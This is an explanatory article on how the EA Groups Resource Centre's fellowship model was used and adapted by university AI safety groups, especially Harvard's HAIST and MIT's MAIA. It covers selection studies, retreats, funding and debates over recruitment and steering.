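# Using the EA Groups Resource Centre to run AI safety student groups

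## What the Centre for Effective Altruism tells student organisers to do

Effective altruism is a social movement, and a set of ideas, concerned with finding the best ways to help others and acting on them. Its supporters work on problems such as global poverty, pandemics and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a charity that supports the movement's local groups, many of them student clubs, with small grants, mentors and a public website of guides and templates, the EA Groups Resource Centre. ("EA" is the movement's usual abbreviation for itself.)

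AI safety student groups are university clubs whose members study how to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, often intending to work on the problem after they graduate. From 2022, many of these groups adopted the format in the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) guides, which starts with a short reading course for newcomers and continues with events, retreats and personal attention for the students who stay. However, CEA wrote the guides for effective altruism groups, and its *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* page now suggests that AI safety organisers may be better off with Pathfinder, a separate programme run by the nonprofit Kairos.

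### From the EA Hub to the Resource Centre

Until the start of 2022, organisers looked for this kind of advice on the EA Hub, a community website that also kept the list of local groups. CEA's Brian Tan writes in *Launching the EA Groups Resource Centre* that CEA left the Hub because it was narrowing its focus and would no longer maintain material for organisers, and because CEA's staff found its pages hard to edit. In January 2022, Tan and three colleagues, with some volunteers, opened the Resource Centre as a separate site. The menu on its *Event Advice* page includes guides to registering a club, writing a code of conduct, handing over leadership and responding to the death of a member.

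Some organisers found all this overwhelming. *Launching the new EA Groups Resource Centre* (Robinson, McCurdy and colleagues, 2023) describes a rewrite that drew on more than forty interviews with users. The new site, launched in October 2023, kept more of the advice on its own pages instead of linking to other documents, and put less on each page. CEA added a semester planning template, a checklist for newer members and a guide to what a group might run after its introductory course. It also separated the guidance on career conversations from that on general one-to-one conversations, which the guides treat as a main tool of organising. The current version, *EA Groups Resource Centre 2025* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2025), sorts the guides under eleven headings, from starting a group to the wellbeing of its members.

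### What a group is for

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2023) bases its practical advice on a theory of change, meaning an account of how a group's activities should lead to the results it wants. CEA argues that too few talented people are doing anything substantial about the world's biggest problems, and that this shortage is one of the main things holding back progress. Funding and the spread of ideas matter too, but CEA suspects that others neglect them less. The result it most hopes for is therefore a change of career, which might mean a new job, a new organisation, or help for people who already do useful work. So CEA thinks organisers should concentrate on their most committed members and worry less about shifting a few choices of many people. It adds that career change is only one way of looking at a group's impact, and that organisers should not push people into specific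 careers.

In *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?*, Pijpers, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023) say CEA works with students because they are still deciding what to do with their lives, have time to explore, and form friendships that make them likelier to act on what they learn. Universities have also already selected them for ability. CEA had little evidence at that point that the groups work. The team was counting actions such as career-advice calls and pledges to give to charity, and thought that these alone, from even a small portion of respondents, justified the cost of its programmes. It added that it faced "many tricky counterfactuals". This is the main weakness in the evidence, because a student who takes a pledge after joining a group might have taken it anyway.

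CEA tells organisers to concentrate on a few people because it expects some people to have far more impact than others. In her July 2022 advice to new organisers, Jessica McCurdy of CEA's groups team argued that someone who chooses a career after carefully comparing causes is likely to have orders of magnitude more impact than someone who redirects some donations. She recommended recruiting broadly at the start of term and then dividing time roughly in proportion to impact. She gave no figures for the size of the gap, so a reader who doubts it has less reason to accept the advice. Organisers also have to identify the committed people. The guides ask them to respond to the interest people show over some weeks, which is much easier than predicting it from an application form.

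Groups that follow this advice often picture their work as a funnel, where many newcomers enter at the top, fewer take part in each later stage, and a few committed people come out at the bottom. This helps with planning because it shows where people drop out, but it can also lead organisers to treat members as sales leads. McCurdy values work at the top of the funnel but tells organisers not to use "sales funnel" tactics to keep people who are drifting away. If someone stops coming and has had a few messages, she advises letting them go. She does ask organisers to check whether women, ethnic minorities or poorer students are leaving disproportionately, since that would point to a problem with the group. Attendance is also a poor target, because free snacks will raise it.

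Another risk is that the group comes to exist for its own sake. On its page about what to run after the introductory course, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) directs organisers to an essay on the danger of building a community only to make more community builders. A group can make this mistake by giving many people a very basic understanding of effective altruism when it could have helped fewer people develop much further. McCurdy similarly argues that a sizable portion of the community should be working directly on the big problems, not just "keeping alive a fun place to hang out".

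On the same page, CEA recommends that organisers spend at least 20% of their organising time learning about the problems themselves, because much of the good groups do comes from what their organisers go on to do. CEA often sees organisers help everyone develop except themselves. McCurdy adds that learning helps organisers stay honest, because those who stop can only bluff or have nothing to offer, and clever newcomers will notice either.

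### The introductory fellowship

The format is built mostly around the introductory fellowship, a course of weekly readings and small discussion groups for newcomers. Despite the name, it is not a paid post. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, says fellowships usually last six to ten weeks, with three to ten people in a group, and places them in the early or middle part of a group's funnel. CEA's current definition is narrower. It specifies eight weeks and groups of four to eight, with 1 to 2.5 hours of preparation and a discussion of 1 to 1.5 hours each week, which comes to 16 to 32 hours in total. Student groups developed much of the course. *A collection of resources for Intro Fellowship organisers* (Buhl and Tan, 2022) lists an eight-week curriculum that the Oxford group wrote with CEA and a nine-week one from Harvard, called Arete.

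**Recruitment.** A fellowship suits a small team because one round of publicity fills eight weeks of meetings. The Resource Centre's older page *Your First Event* suggests starting with an introductory event where people can sign up, and says some groups had fewer dropouts when they did this. A newer variant runs the fellowship in the summer before students arrive. In *College students*, Bluhm (2026) reports that Princeton's group had more than 130 sign-ups for its online summer fellowship, with ten facilitators running fourteen discussion groups. She recommends recruiting incoming first-years because they have no ties to other clubs yet. Her evidence that summer participants take the course more seriously is still early, and she is urging others to adopt the idea.

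Newcomers apply by filling in a form and, at some universities, sitting an interview. Organisers then sort the people they accept into discussion groups, each with a facilitator, often a student from an earlier round.

**The weekly session.** The Centre for Effective Altruism's guide *What’s the point of the Introduction to Effective Altruism Program?* tells these facilitators that their job is to get participants to discuss the week's content among themselves, not to teach it. CEA doesn't expect anyone to finish the eight weeks as an expert or with a settled career plan. An older and longer guide, *Running Program Sessions*, uses much of the same wording and includes a sample timetable for a ninety-minute session: five minutes for arrivals, ten for an icebreaker, thirty for discussion, five for a break, thirty for an exercise and further talk, and ten to finish. It recommends that people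 raise a hand to speak if there are more than four participants. It also asks facilitators to spend at least twenty minutes of each early session letting people get to know one another, partly because its writers suspect that people who like the others in the room are more likely to stay.

In one exercise from week two, half the group chooses between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. The other half chooses between 100 certain deaths and a 10% chance of 500 deaths. With 500 lives at stake, these are the same choice, yet people often take the safe option in the first wording and the gamble in the second. The exercise shows newcomers how much wording can sway them. It also introduces expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, which is 450 lives saved for the gamble and 400 for the safe option.

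Facilitating and teaching overlap more than the guides suggest. In week one, participants discuss James Orbinski, a doctor who had to choose among patients when casualties overwhelmed him. *Running Program Sessions* lists the answers facilitators should hope to hear, including "Yes!" to whether we should prioritise as he did. The same guide also asks facilitators to make clear when they are explaining a core idea, playing devil's advocate or giving their own opinion, and to prompt the group with reasons why it might be wrong. A good facilitator can do both, but good ones have been scarce. The *Group discussion facilitator training guide* calls the lack of skilled moderators a past bottleneck for large fellowships. A group without enough of them can instead send its newcomers to the free online course run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA's *Intro to effective altruism* page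 reports a community of more than 3,000 learners from over 50 countries.

Not everyone agrees that the course should last eight weeks. In the comments on Buhl and Tan's guide, a reader asked about the Rotterdam student group's four-week course. Buhl guessed that four sessions leave too little time to teach the core ideas or make friends, and that few students would commit to four weeks but refuse eight. Jan Wehner, an organiser of the Rotterdam group, replied that several participants had joined because four weeks was a small commitment, and that in his experience friendships come more from socials and shared work than from the course. He conceded that his group had found no room for animal welfare. Neither had data, but Buhl said she would like a group to run both versions and compare them.

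The last session is mostly a feedback survey, and afterwards the organiser has to find something for the people who want more. CEA's test for any follow-up activity is whether it will increase members' motivation or ability to enter a high-impact career. The best help is often outside the group, at the movement's conferences or in an internship, and the organiser's job is to know what is available and tell members about it. Organisers can also take a more advanced course alongside their members. CEA's example is a biosecurity course from BlueDot Impact, which runs such courses online. Studying it together would count towards the organiser's own 20%.

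### Can organisers tell in advance who will stay?

Organisers of a popular fellowship have to choose whom to admit. Yale's group used to advise other groups to be selective, arguing that a small, keen cohort attends better and gets more attention. Then its organisers noticed that a few people who had barely got in had become some of the most engaged members, so they checked the group's records.

McCurdy and Woodside compared two rankings for each of four cohorts between spring 2019 and summer 2020. The first was based on interviewers' scores for applicants, from 1 to 5 on each of six criteria. The second ranked the admitted fellows, at most 17 per cohort, by their later engagement with the group. Becoming president ranked highest, followed by other committee roles, facilitating, attending events and so on, down to dropping out and never coming back. They compared the rankings using Spearman's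 rho, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For *n* people without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a person's two ranks.

| Cohort | People interviewed | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 |

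None of these differs significantly from zero. But with around fifteen people in a cohort, rho has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so no single cohort could have revealed a modest relationship. Four results scattered around zero do make a strong relationship unlikely.

Commenters raised a more serious objection, that the study covers only people whom Yale admitted, all of whom had scored fairly well. One commenter compared this to professional basketball, where height has little to do with pay because every player is already tall, but teams should still pick tall players. McCurdy and Woodside replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed for the spring cohorts, so scores in those cohorts still varied a good deal. They could not just add the rejected applicants to the analysis, because the fellowship itself draws people into the group. They knew of only about three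 rejected applicants who had ever become involved, all of whom had reapplied and completed the course.

The effective altruism group at the London School of Economics (LSE) then ran a similar test on its first fellowship, for which it had rejected about 60% of applicants. Instead of interviewing applicants individually, it had put them in online rooms of four to six and watched them discuss an article, an estimation problem and a moral trade-off. Total application scores again failed to predict engagement, but they did predict how well fellows contributed to discussions. A score one standard deviation higher went with discussion marks 0.72 standard deviations higher. Only the group interview scores contributed to this prediction. Higher scores on the written application went with less engagement, though the LSE organisers thought this might be noise.

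The LSE and Yale results conflict less than they appear to. LSE's interview was a trial group discussion, the same activity in which it predicted performance, and its organisers measured engagement only during the course, whereas Yale followed people for longer. The LSE organisers also found that splitting the application score into its components raised the share of variation in overall performance that it explained from 35% to 69%. In a sample this small, some of that gain would appear whatever the components were.

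Both studies are weak evidence, but they are useful for the modest practical question of how to select applicants. They give an organiser little reason to trust a fine ranking of plausible applicants. They do not show that screening is pointless, since everyone in the Yale study had already filled in a form, done some reading and turned up for an interview. Yale's organisers drew about the right conclusion. They planned to accept everyone above a baseline, found six facilitators for up to thirty fellows, and promised anyone left over a place in a later round if they applied again. In 2026, Bluhm similarly advised organisers to filter lightly, for people who seem keen to attend every session.

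### Events and retreats

Alongside the fellowship, the guides suggest one-off events such as introductory talks, discussion groups, outside speakers, dinners, socials and co-working sessions. *Your First Event* says the choice should depend on who is coming. If more than half the audience is new to the ideas, organisers should run a talk, a workshop or a discussion of a short reading, because newcomers at a social mostly talk to each other and leave with a mistaken impression. For a more experienced group, a picnic is enough. Because first impressions last, every early event should include a plain explanation of effective altruism and touch on more than one cause.

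A retreat is a much bigger commitment for everyone, since members go away together for two or more days, usually out of the city. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2024) expects 15 to 25 people at a university retreat and describes three formats. In an unconference, the participants propose and lead the sessions, which saves the organisers work. An objective-focused retreat has one goal, such as helping recent graduates of the fellowship with their career plans. A casual retreat is for fun and friendship. Whichever format they choose, organisers should decide what the retreat is for and tell people beforehand.

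CEA advises organisers to choose a modest venue and "optimize for coziness", with candles and shared cooking. If only an expensive-looking place is available, it advises them to explain the choice, because attendees often wonder whether the money could have done more good elsewhere. It also recommends that career workshops end with specific next steps and that someone follow up on them afterwards.

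The guidance on retreats, which organisers had already argued about in 2022 and 2023, has some research behind it. Farestvedt (2024), in *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats*, interviewed eleven organisers and four attendees and reviewed the surveys and budgets of fifteen retreats that CEA had funded. University retreats had a median of 15 attendees and a median grant of $2,061, and across all the retreats the venue took about 60% of the budget. Attendees most often reported gaining deeper connections with other members, and mentioned career progress less often. Farestvedt argues that these connections lead to impact because acquaintances who become friends feel at home in the group and stay long enough to become organisers or take other significant steps.

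That chain is plausible, but her data cover only its first step. Most of the surveys were done on the final day, when people tend to feel warmly about a weekend away, and nobody compared attendees with similar students who stayed at home. Organisers generally said that the retreat had hurt their studies. People who had been on a retreat before seemed to gain less from another, unless it had a specific aim. Farestvedt also collected the most impressive stories she could find. In one, an attendee at a 2022 retreat in Hungary probably met a future employer there and later took a job at an AI safety organisation. In another, a 2024 retreat for universities in the American Midwest led to the founding of a new AI safety group.

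## How AI safety groups adapted the format in 2022, and what Harvard changed

In 2022, AI safety groups mostly kept the format of the introductory fellowship and changed the readings. They usually taught AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The main version of the course covers alignment, the problem of getting such systems to do what people intend.

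AGISF began in Cambridge, England, where the only regular AI safety activity in late 2020 was a paper discussion group. Newcomers lacked the background and drifted away, while people who knew the field learned little. The AI researcher Richard Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum, and Cambridge's effective altruism group built a programme around it, borrowing the format of the effective altruism fellowship. According to *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, participants meet in groups of four to six, matched by how much they already know, and discuss the week's readings with a facilitator for an hour and a half. The first half of the course covers the arguments for worrying about AGI, and the second half covers technical proposals for making it safe. Participants then spend a few weeks on a project of their own.

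In summer 2021 the Cambridge organisers ran the course online for 168 people, about 120 of whom attended at least three quarters of the discussions. In a survey after the course, participants said they were 10% more likely, on average, to pursue a career in AI safety. The organisers asked for both the "before" and "after" figures in that survey, because applicants might exaggerate their interest to get a place. That deals with the exaggeration but relies on people remembering what they used to think, and only 83 of the 168 responded. The team later founded BlueDot Impact, which took over the course, according to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals Alignment*. BlueDot Impact says more than 10,000 people have now taken its courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity.

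### Why organisers set up separate groups

Part of the case for AI safety groups was that about fifty university effective altruism groups had used an introductory fellowship to get started, so an AGISF reading group might help an AI safety club get started too. Nine university groups ran the alignment course in spring 2022. An organiser with no time to facilitate could advertise the online version to computer science students instead, and the advertising might take a couple of hours.

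Georgia Tech's effective altruism group had the most encouraging early numbers. Its AI course had 33 participants between February and April 2022, around 30 of whom had never been involved with the group before. By the end, about 15 planned to work in AI safety. Such plans are easy to announce at the end of a course, but whatever the students did next, the course had reached people whom the club had not. Offering a free book to everyone who filled in the one-minute interest form probably helped.

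Organisers at Stanford noticed the same thing. Their effective altruism group held open dinners on Mondays, and Mukobi (2022) reports in *The Tree of Life* that emails advertising a speaker on AI alignment brought in many students the organisers had never met. Some of them had heard of the introductory fellowship and decided not to apply. Some people in the existing group also felt it had become an AI club with no room for other causes. The organisers split off Stanford AI Alignment in spring 2022, which let the original group go back to comparing causes and let the new one recruit students who might dislike effective altruism or not care about it. Mukobi gives no counts, so it's hard to say how many students the original group had been missing.

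Mukobi's plan for the new group followed the usual funnel, presented as a tree. Free food and books would bring students to an introductory session, organisers would use AGISF to identify those who were interested in the work and suited to it, and those who continued would get weekly co-working sessions, regular one-to-one meetings and help finding a job. He estimated that an organiser working ten hours a week could support sixteen people on the course and five committed members. He didn't recommend the plan to a new community unless it had an established effective altruism group or at least four part-time organisers. In June 2023 he added a note that the first year had been quite successful but had diverged significantly from some of these plans. *The Tree of Life* is therefore better evidence of organisers' aims in 2022 than of what Stanford students experienced.

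AI safety groups also worried that teaching students about powerful AI, and then training them in machine learning, could produce people who make AI more capable without making it safer. General effective altruism groups mostly do not have this worry. Partly because of this risk, Mukobi wanted to select for altruism and a concern for safety. Harvard's organisers aimed their technical training at students who had already taken an introductory course on the risks of AI.

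### Harvard's first semester

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) started in spring 2022. Its founder, Alexander Davies, told the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, that he had come across arguments about the dangers of powerful AI while doing machine learning research. He wanted to create the intellectual community he had lacked when he first became interested.

In the semester before HAIST started, students did outreach about existential risk, meaning threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They handed out copies of *The Precipice*, a book on the subject, and ran reading groups and weekly dinners. Davies then emailed people he knew were interested in AI safety, most of whom had read the book or taken Harvard's Arete fellowship or AGISF. Nearly all of them joined. He credited the earlier outreach with a big part of HAIST's success, so a group that copied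 only HAIST's meetings would leave out the work that brought people to them.

The rough test for admission was whether someone was considering a career in alignment. After three months HAIST had more than fifteen active members, nearly all of whom were seriously considering careers in AI safety. Given the admission test, these members were already leaning that way when they joined. Gathering them and keeping them coming was useful, but it is different from persuading people to consider the field.

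Members met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30 with dinner, and nobody had to prepare. They spent about half of each meeting silently reading a paper, usually in print, and then discussed it. This meant everyone had done the reading, busy students could come without feeling guilty, and the organisers could plan a session by picking a paper. The papers were fairly technical. Davies thought which papers they read mattered less than having everyone in a room learning something together, although he doubted the meetings would have worked if several members hadn't already known the field.

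HAIST also prioritised research over general discussion of existential risk. Its organisers wanted students to see alignment as an interesting problem as well as an important one. They thought that working on research would build skills and make the group more credible to employers. They also thought it was better for morale, because members were doing something about a frightening subject.

This was a change from the effective altruism fellowship, which spends much of its time on how to choose between problems. A student who joins HAIST because neural networks are fascinating may never compare AI with other problems. HAIST was skipping a valuable step if CEA's McCurdy is right about the value of comparing causes carefully. But if AI is the most pressing problem, the step matters less, and leaving it out lets in good researchers who would never have applied to an effective altruism course.

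### From fifteen students to 130

HAIST expanded quickly in autumn 2022, alongside a sister group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). The organisers describe the term in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, published near its end. They had planned to focus on machine learning skills and research, but so many good candidates applied that the introductory course took up most of their attention.

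The organisers advertised through the mailing lists and course sites of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends. They mainly pitched interesting technical problems that also happened to be extremely important. More than 230 people applied, and about 130 enrolled in thirteen weekly groups. About 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote their account.

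Roughly 43% of applicants never enrolled, and about 54% of those who enrolled had stopped coming, which left around a quarter of the original applicants. The 43% includes people the organisers turned down, so only the 54% is a dropout rate, and it could have risen before the course ended. That rate looks high next to AGISF's 2021 course, where 71% of participants attended at least three quarters of their discussions, though the two groups of organisers measured different things. Two smaller groups on AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions should handle AI, kept 14 of their 15 participants that same term.

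Sixty people is still a lot for a new club. The thirteen groups started with an average of ten members each, about twice the size AGISF recommended, so a typical group could lose half its members and still hold a decent discussion. Large groups also put less pressure on each person to turn up, which may be one reason so many didn't, though the organisers did not test this.

They also ran two retreats, and 85 different people attended one or both. That number includes discussion leaders, research mentors and guests from organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, so fewer than 85 were students who had made it through the funnel. Trevor Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan ran the retreats, though Levin later changed his mind about parts of this way of organising. The organisers thought the retreats were unusually impactful because several participants at each said they were significantly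 more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field, but they gave no exact numbers.

### Moving the reading into the meeting

Harvard's organisers based their introductory course on AGISF and thought that any curriculum they wrote from scratch would have been much worse. Their biggest change was to schedule time for newcomers to read together, as HAIST's members already did.

| | AGISF | Harvard and MIT, autumn 2022 |
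|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 7 of 1.5 hours | 10 of 2 hours |
| Total time in meetings | 10.5 hours | 20 hours |
| Preparation between meetings | about 14 to 17.5 hours | none |
| Total commitment | about 24.5 to 28 hours | 20 hours |

Students spent nearly twice as long in meetings but less time on the course overall. The organisers reported much better comprehension, possibly because people were no longer rushing through the readings just before they met, and better discussions, because everyone had the material fresh in mind. They saw no sign that two-hour meetings tired people out, a concern others had raised, possibly because switching between reading and talking kept participants alert.

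Reading during meetings limited how much participants read, a drawback the organisers didn't dwell on. If participants spent about half of each meeting reading, as HAIST's members had in the spring, they read for around ten hours in total. A conscientious AGISF participant would have read for well over that. The format looks worthwhile only because many participants in an ordinary reading group are not conscientious, and a student who reads for an hour in the meeting learns more than one who skims for twenty minutes on the way there.

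The organisers experimented with the readings. They watched how the groups that met early in the week got on with a text, and if it went badly they replaced it before the later groups met. Sometimes they deliberately gave different groups different readings. They did not compare reading in the meeting with reading at home in this way, so the evidence for their best-known change, having people read in the meeting, is their impression of how the discussions went.

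The facilitators were also more experienced than the students from an earlier round who usually fill the role. At Harvard and MIT, all but one of the reading group facilitators had done research on their group's topic, and most were PhD students. The organisers, who had confirmed most of the facilitators over the summer, thought their experience improved the teaching and made the programme look more serious. But few universities have a dozen alignment researchers nearby with time to facilitate.

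### What went wrong

The organisers admitted that they had put too much into the introductory course and too little into activities for people who already knew the basics. MAIA didn't offer advanced meetings until late in the term. A programme that matched twenty students with research mentors only started in late October, so most of the students did little research. There was also confusion over who was doing which task.

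In its guides, CEA warns against much the same mistake by advising organisers to focus on their most committed members. HAIST had started that way in the spring, but it is hard to turn away many good applicants, and introductory groups are easier to add than research projects.

Another mistake was leaving the technical material too late. Many participants said their favourite part was the recent work on interpretability, which tries to explain what is happening inside a neural network. AGISF put arguments first and technical proposals second, so this work came in weeks seven and eight, after many people had left. The organisers wanted to bring some of the technical work forward. They may have been right, but only people who stayed until week seven could name it as their favourite, and those who left in week three might have wanted something else.

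An organiser from the University of Southern California described the opposite difficulty in the comments. The group had combined AGISF with material from a more technical course, and members seemed to prefer the technical material, especially the coding assignments. But many were still not convinced that AGI threatened human existence this century, so the organiser planned to add more of the conceptual arguments.

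Dropout was significantly higher at MIT's group, MAIA, than at Harvard's. The organisers suggested this might be because MAIA started later, had no office and attracted fewer groups of friends, or because MIT students might just dislike reading groups. Nearly all of Harvard's sessions took place in one comfortable office, while MAIA's moved between classrooms. The groups differed in too many ways to tell how much the room mattered, but the organisers made getting an office for MAIA one of their first priorities.

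The same commenter asked whether a group without experienced researchers should start a research programme. One of the Boston organisers advised against it. The organiser guessed that Harvard and MIT had six to ten projects running, with almost no participants who had done research before, and that most of the value was in what the students learned. The organiser thought that badly mentored projects could frustrate people and put them off AI safety, and that teaching machine learning skills would be nearly as valuable and much easier to do well.

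### What Harvard kept, and who paid for it

Despite these changes, much of HAIST would have been familiar to an effective altruism organiser. Davies drew the group's plan as a funnel that ended in more safety researchers, with separate routes for different kinds of research job. The group ran an introductory fellowship, retreats and weekly socials, and its organisers gave the keenest participants personal attention and introduced them to professionals in the field.

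CEA treated the Harvard timetable as compatible with its own advice. In October 2023 it was pointing organisers to AGISF, including a version with all the readings inside a single two-hour session each week (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2023). CEA had also received the money for HAIST's office, a $250,000 grant recommended by Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) to rent and refurbish a temporary space for one year. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard AI Safety Office* dates the grant to August 2022, just before the term in which HAIST grew quickly. For comparison, the median CEA grant for a university retreat was about $2,000.

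More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week running the courses, office and retreats, and several worked on the groups nearly full-time. They told smaller groups not to expect this much staffing, and advised them to get one or two core programmes right before expanding.

Later grants went through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a local organisation that supports AI safety work. Open Philanthropy recommended $387,741 for CBAI's outreach and courses, including support for both student groups. It also recommended $151,678 for Harvard's office and $143,751 for one at MIT, which dealt with the problem MAIA had complained about. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Harvard AI Safety Team* (2023) lists $550,000 for the Harvard group in November 2023. Good Ventures awarded $612,470 for MAIA's office and running costs the following month, and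 gave $1,170,000 towards both groups' running costs in October 2024.

These grants and the first office grant total about $3.3 million, though some of the $387,741 went to other CBAI work. Only the first $250,000 could have contributed to the autumn 2022 results. Still, for an organiser copying Harvard, silent reading costs less than the rest of the programme.

### The course today

HAIST is now the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). AISST's *Our Mission* describes the group's purpose as reducing catastrophic risks from AI through research, education and "capacity building", which roughly means preparing more people to do this work.

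AISST has shortened its introductory technical course. For spring 2026, the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* offered eight weekly two-hour meetings, with a meal, at the group's Harvard Square office. The total of sixteen hours is the bottom of the range in CEA's definition of a fellowship. Participants should already understand basic machine learning, and the facilitators are still members with research experience. AISST has typically had more than a hundred applicants a semester and accepted around half. Students more interested in law and government can take a separate policy course, or do both.

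Reading during the meeting has lasted, at least where people meet in person. In its 2025 summer announcement, *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, AISST offered in-person participants two-hour sessions with no outside reading, and online participants one-hour sessions with about an hour of reading beforehand. Presumably fewer people want to read silently on a video call, and the group can't serve them dinner.

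MIT's version is similar. MAIA's *Get Involved* advertised an eight-week course for autumn 2026 with dinner, no work between meetings and sections of about ten students. Each section has two facilitators, which should help with groups that large. MAIA welcomes machine learning experience but doesn't require it. Its spring 2026 curriculum, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), begins with self-paced machine learning basics, then covers the direction of AI progress, the ways training can go wrong and, finally, technical approaches to safety.

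In 2022 Harvard's HAIST gathered its members first and built a large introductory course afterwards, but AISST now generally expects membership applicants to have finished one of its courses. It had around 95 members in 2025, with weekly research discussions, a weekend workshop each semester and 24-hour access to the office. According to AISST (2024), members released more than 24 technical papers and works on AI governance in the summer of 2024, and undergraduates led or did a substantial part of the research for many of them.

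## Is the model too focused on recruitment? The arguments of 2022 and 2023

While AI safety groups were copying the introductory fellowship, people who knew the original well were arguing about whether it taught students to think or mostly recruited them. Some critics said that groups steered newcomers towards conclusions their organisers had already reached. Others thought AI safety groups spent too long on discussion and club life when they could be getting students into jobs or research.

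### Steering newcomers

In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, Hawking (2022) explained why he and several friends had kept away from effective altruism at university. One friend took the introductory fellowship, where the organisers invited criticism in the first session. They thanked him for his criticism but gave no satisfying answer, and kept building on the claims he doubted. Hawking disliked being offered a walk with a committee member for career advice, which reminded him of student religious groups. He also objected to organisers who read from a script when introducing the movement, or who logged private conversations in a contacts database without asking.

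Hawking blamed the target organisers had learned to aim for, which was more "highly engaged EAs", people who had made the movement's ideas central to their plans. The easiest way to get them is to favour whoever agrees quickly. He imagined two students at a first session. Alice disputes the assumptions, gets polite thanks and is unimpressed. Bob has no idea what to do with his life, half hopes someone will tell him, and is thrilled. An organiser trying to meet the target talks to Bob. Any one such choice may be sensible, but people like Bob go on to run groups and recruit people like themselves. Growth makes this worse, because in a movement that doubles every year, half the members have belonged for less than a year.

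This is a good account of how a group could go wrong, but the evidence that any did is anecdotal. One commenter pointed out that it is just as easy to invent a sceptic who joins and an aimless believer who wanders off to another stall. A Cambridge organiser gave a rough count from a freshers' fair with 2,000 to 3,000 visitors, where people at a nearby table overheard about ten groups of three, or 1 to 2% of those who passed, calling effective altruism a cult. Nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have joined. But Hawking was right that people rarely explain why they left, so a lack of complaints is also weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

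James, who worked for the Global Challenges Project, which wrote guides for student organisers, accepted Hawking's advice but doubted his diagnosis. Most organisers he knew had a few hours a week and ran their groups too chaotically to optimise for anything. They talked to people who already agreed with them because those conversations were easier. If so, organisers need more time and help, and changing what they aim for would do little. He also suggested a rule: "It's not your job to make someone an EA".

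Fifteen months later, a student who had just resigned as president of Columbia's effective altruism group gave a more detailed account. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (August 2023), he described asking the five participants in a fellowship he facilitated which problem they thought most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health, and two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. He urged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

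This is better evidence than Hawking's, because he was reporting his own actions. It also shows how a group can come to agree without anyone changing their mind. If the students who like the weeks on AI and existential risk get all the attention, the rest conclude that the group has no place for them and leave, and the next organisers come from those who stayed.

His suspicion of the two students' reasoning is harder to defend. He thought something had probably gone wrong if a person with no background in AI finished the course believing it was the most important problem. Commenters replied that nobody needs a degree in climate science to put climate change first, and that two out of five is weak evidence of groupthink. One proposed the better test of whether the students could give their reasons in their own words. The former president also conceded that he probably overestimated how much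 facilitators influence people, since those who become highly engaged mostly held similar views beforehand. That weakens the charge of manipulation, but a group that selects for agreement still has too few people who will challenge its views.

McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, replied that he was not alone and that her team had been following these problems. Earlier in 2023 she had given a talk, *Potential Pitfalls in University EA Community Building*, about an invented organiser called Zealous Zack, who answers a sceptic with great confidence and hurries off to the next person. She said the talk was based on anecdotes. In her reply, she added that CEA's most common reason for declining to support a group was that its organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding the arguments. CEA's interviewers tested this by presenting organisers with counterarguments. The interviews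 are a sensible check on who gets support, but McCurdy admitted that they let some people through, and they can't show what facilitators do once term starts.

An AI safety group avoids part of the problem because its name states its focus, whereas a club that invites students to work out how to do the most good and then nudges them all towards AI is misleading them. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, responded to the Columbia post by suggesting that AI safety should have its own movement, partly so that effective altruism could return to the question of how to do the most good. Another commenter feared that separate groups would contain even less disagreement. *Ideas for Improving Epistemics in AI Safety Outreach*, also from August 2023, applied the criticism directly to AI safety clubs. It argued that organisers who want more people working on the problem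 have an incentive not to worry much about whether their arguments are solid, and that many are not experts in the subject.

### Paying organisers

The former Columbia president said he had received "an outrageous amount of money" for running a college club. The money hadn't made him take the role more seriously, and he thought most organisers came from wealthy families and didn't need it. He proposed paying only those in financial need, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour.

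This money came mainly from a fellowship that Open Philanthropy ran separately from CEA. It offered American undergraduates $45,000 to $80,000 a year, scaled down for part-time work, and most recipients worked fifteen hours a week or less. The full-time rate comes to between $22.50 and $40 an hour over a 2,000-hour year, while one commenter's college paid its student workers $9 or $10.

Commenters worried more about how the money might affect people's judgement than about waste. A student who thinks funders prefer AI safety may gradually come to prefer it too without noticing the incentive, though nobody tested this. On the other hand, one organiser reported at least doubling the time spent on the group after getting funding. McCurdy had worked several part-time jobs at college, and pay let her spend that time on her group instead.

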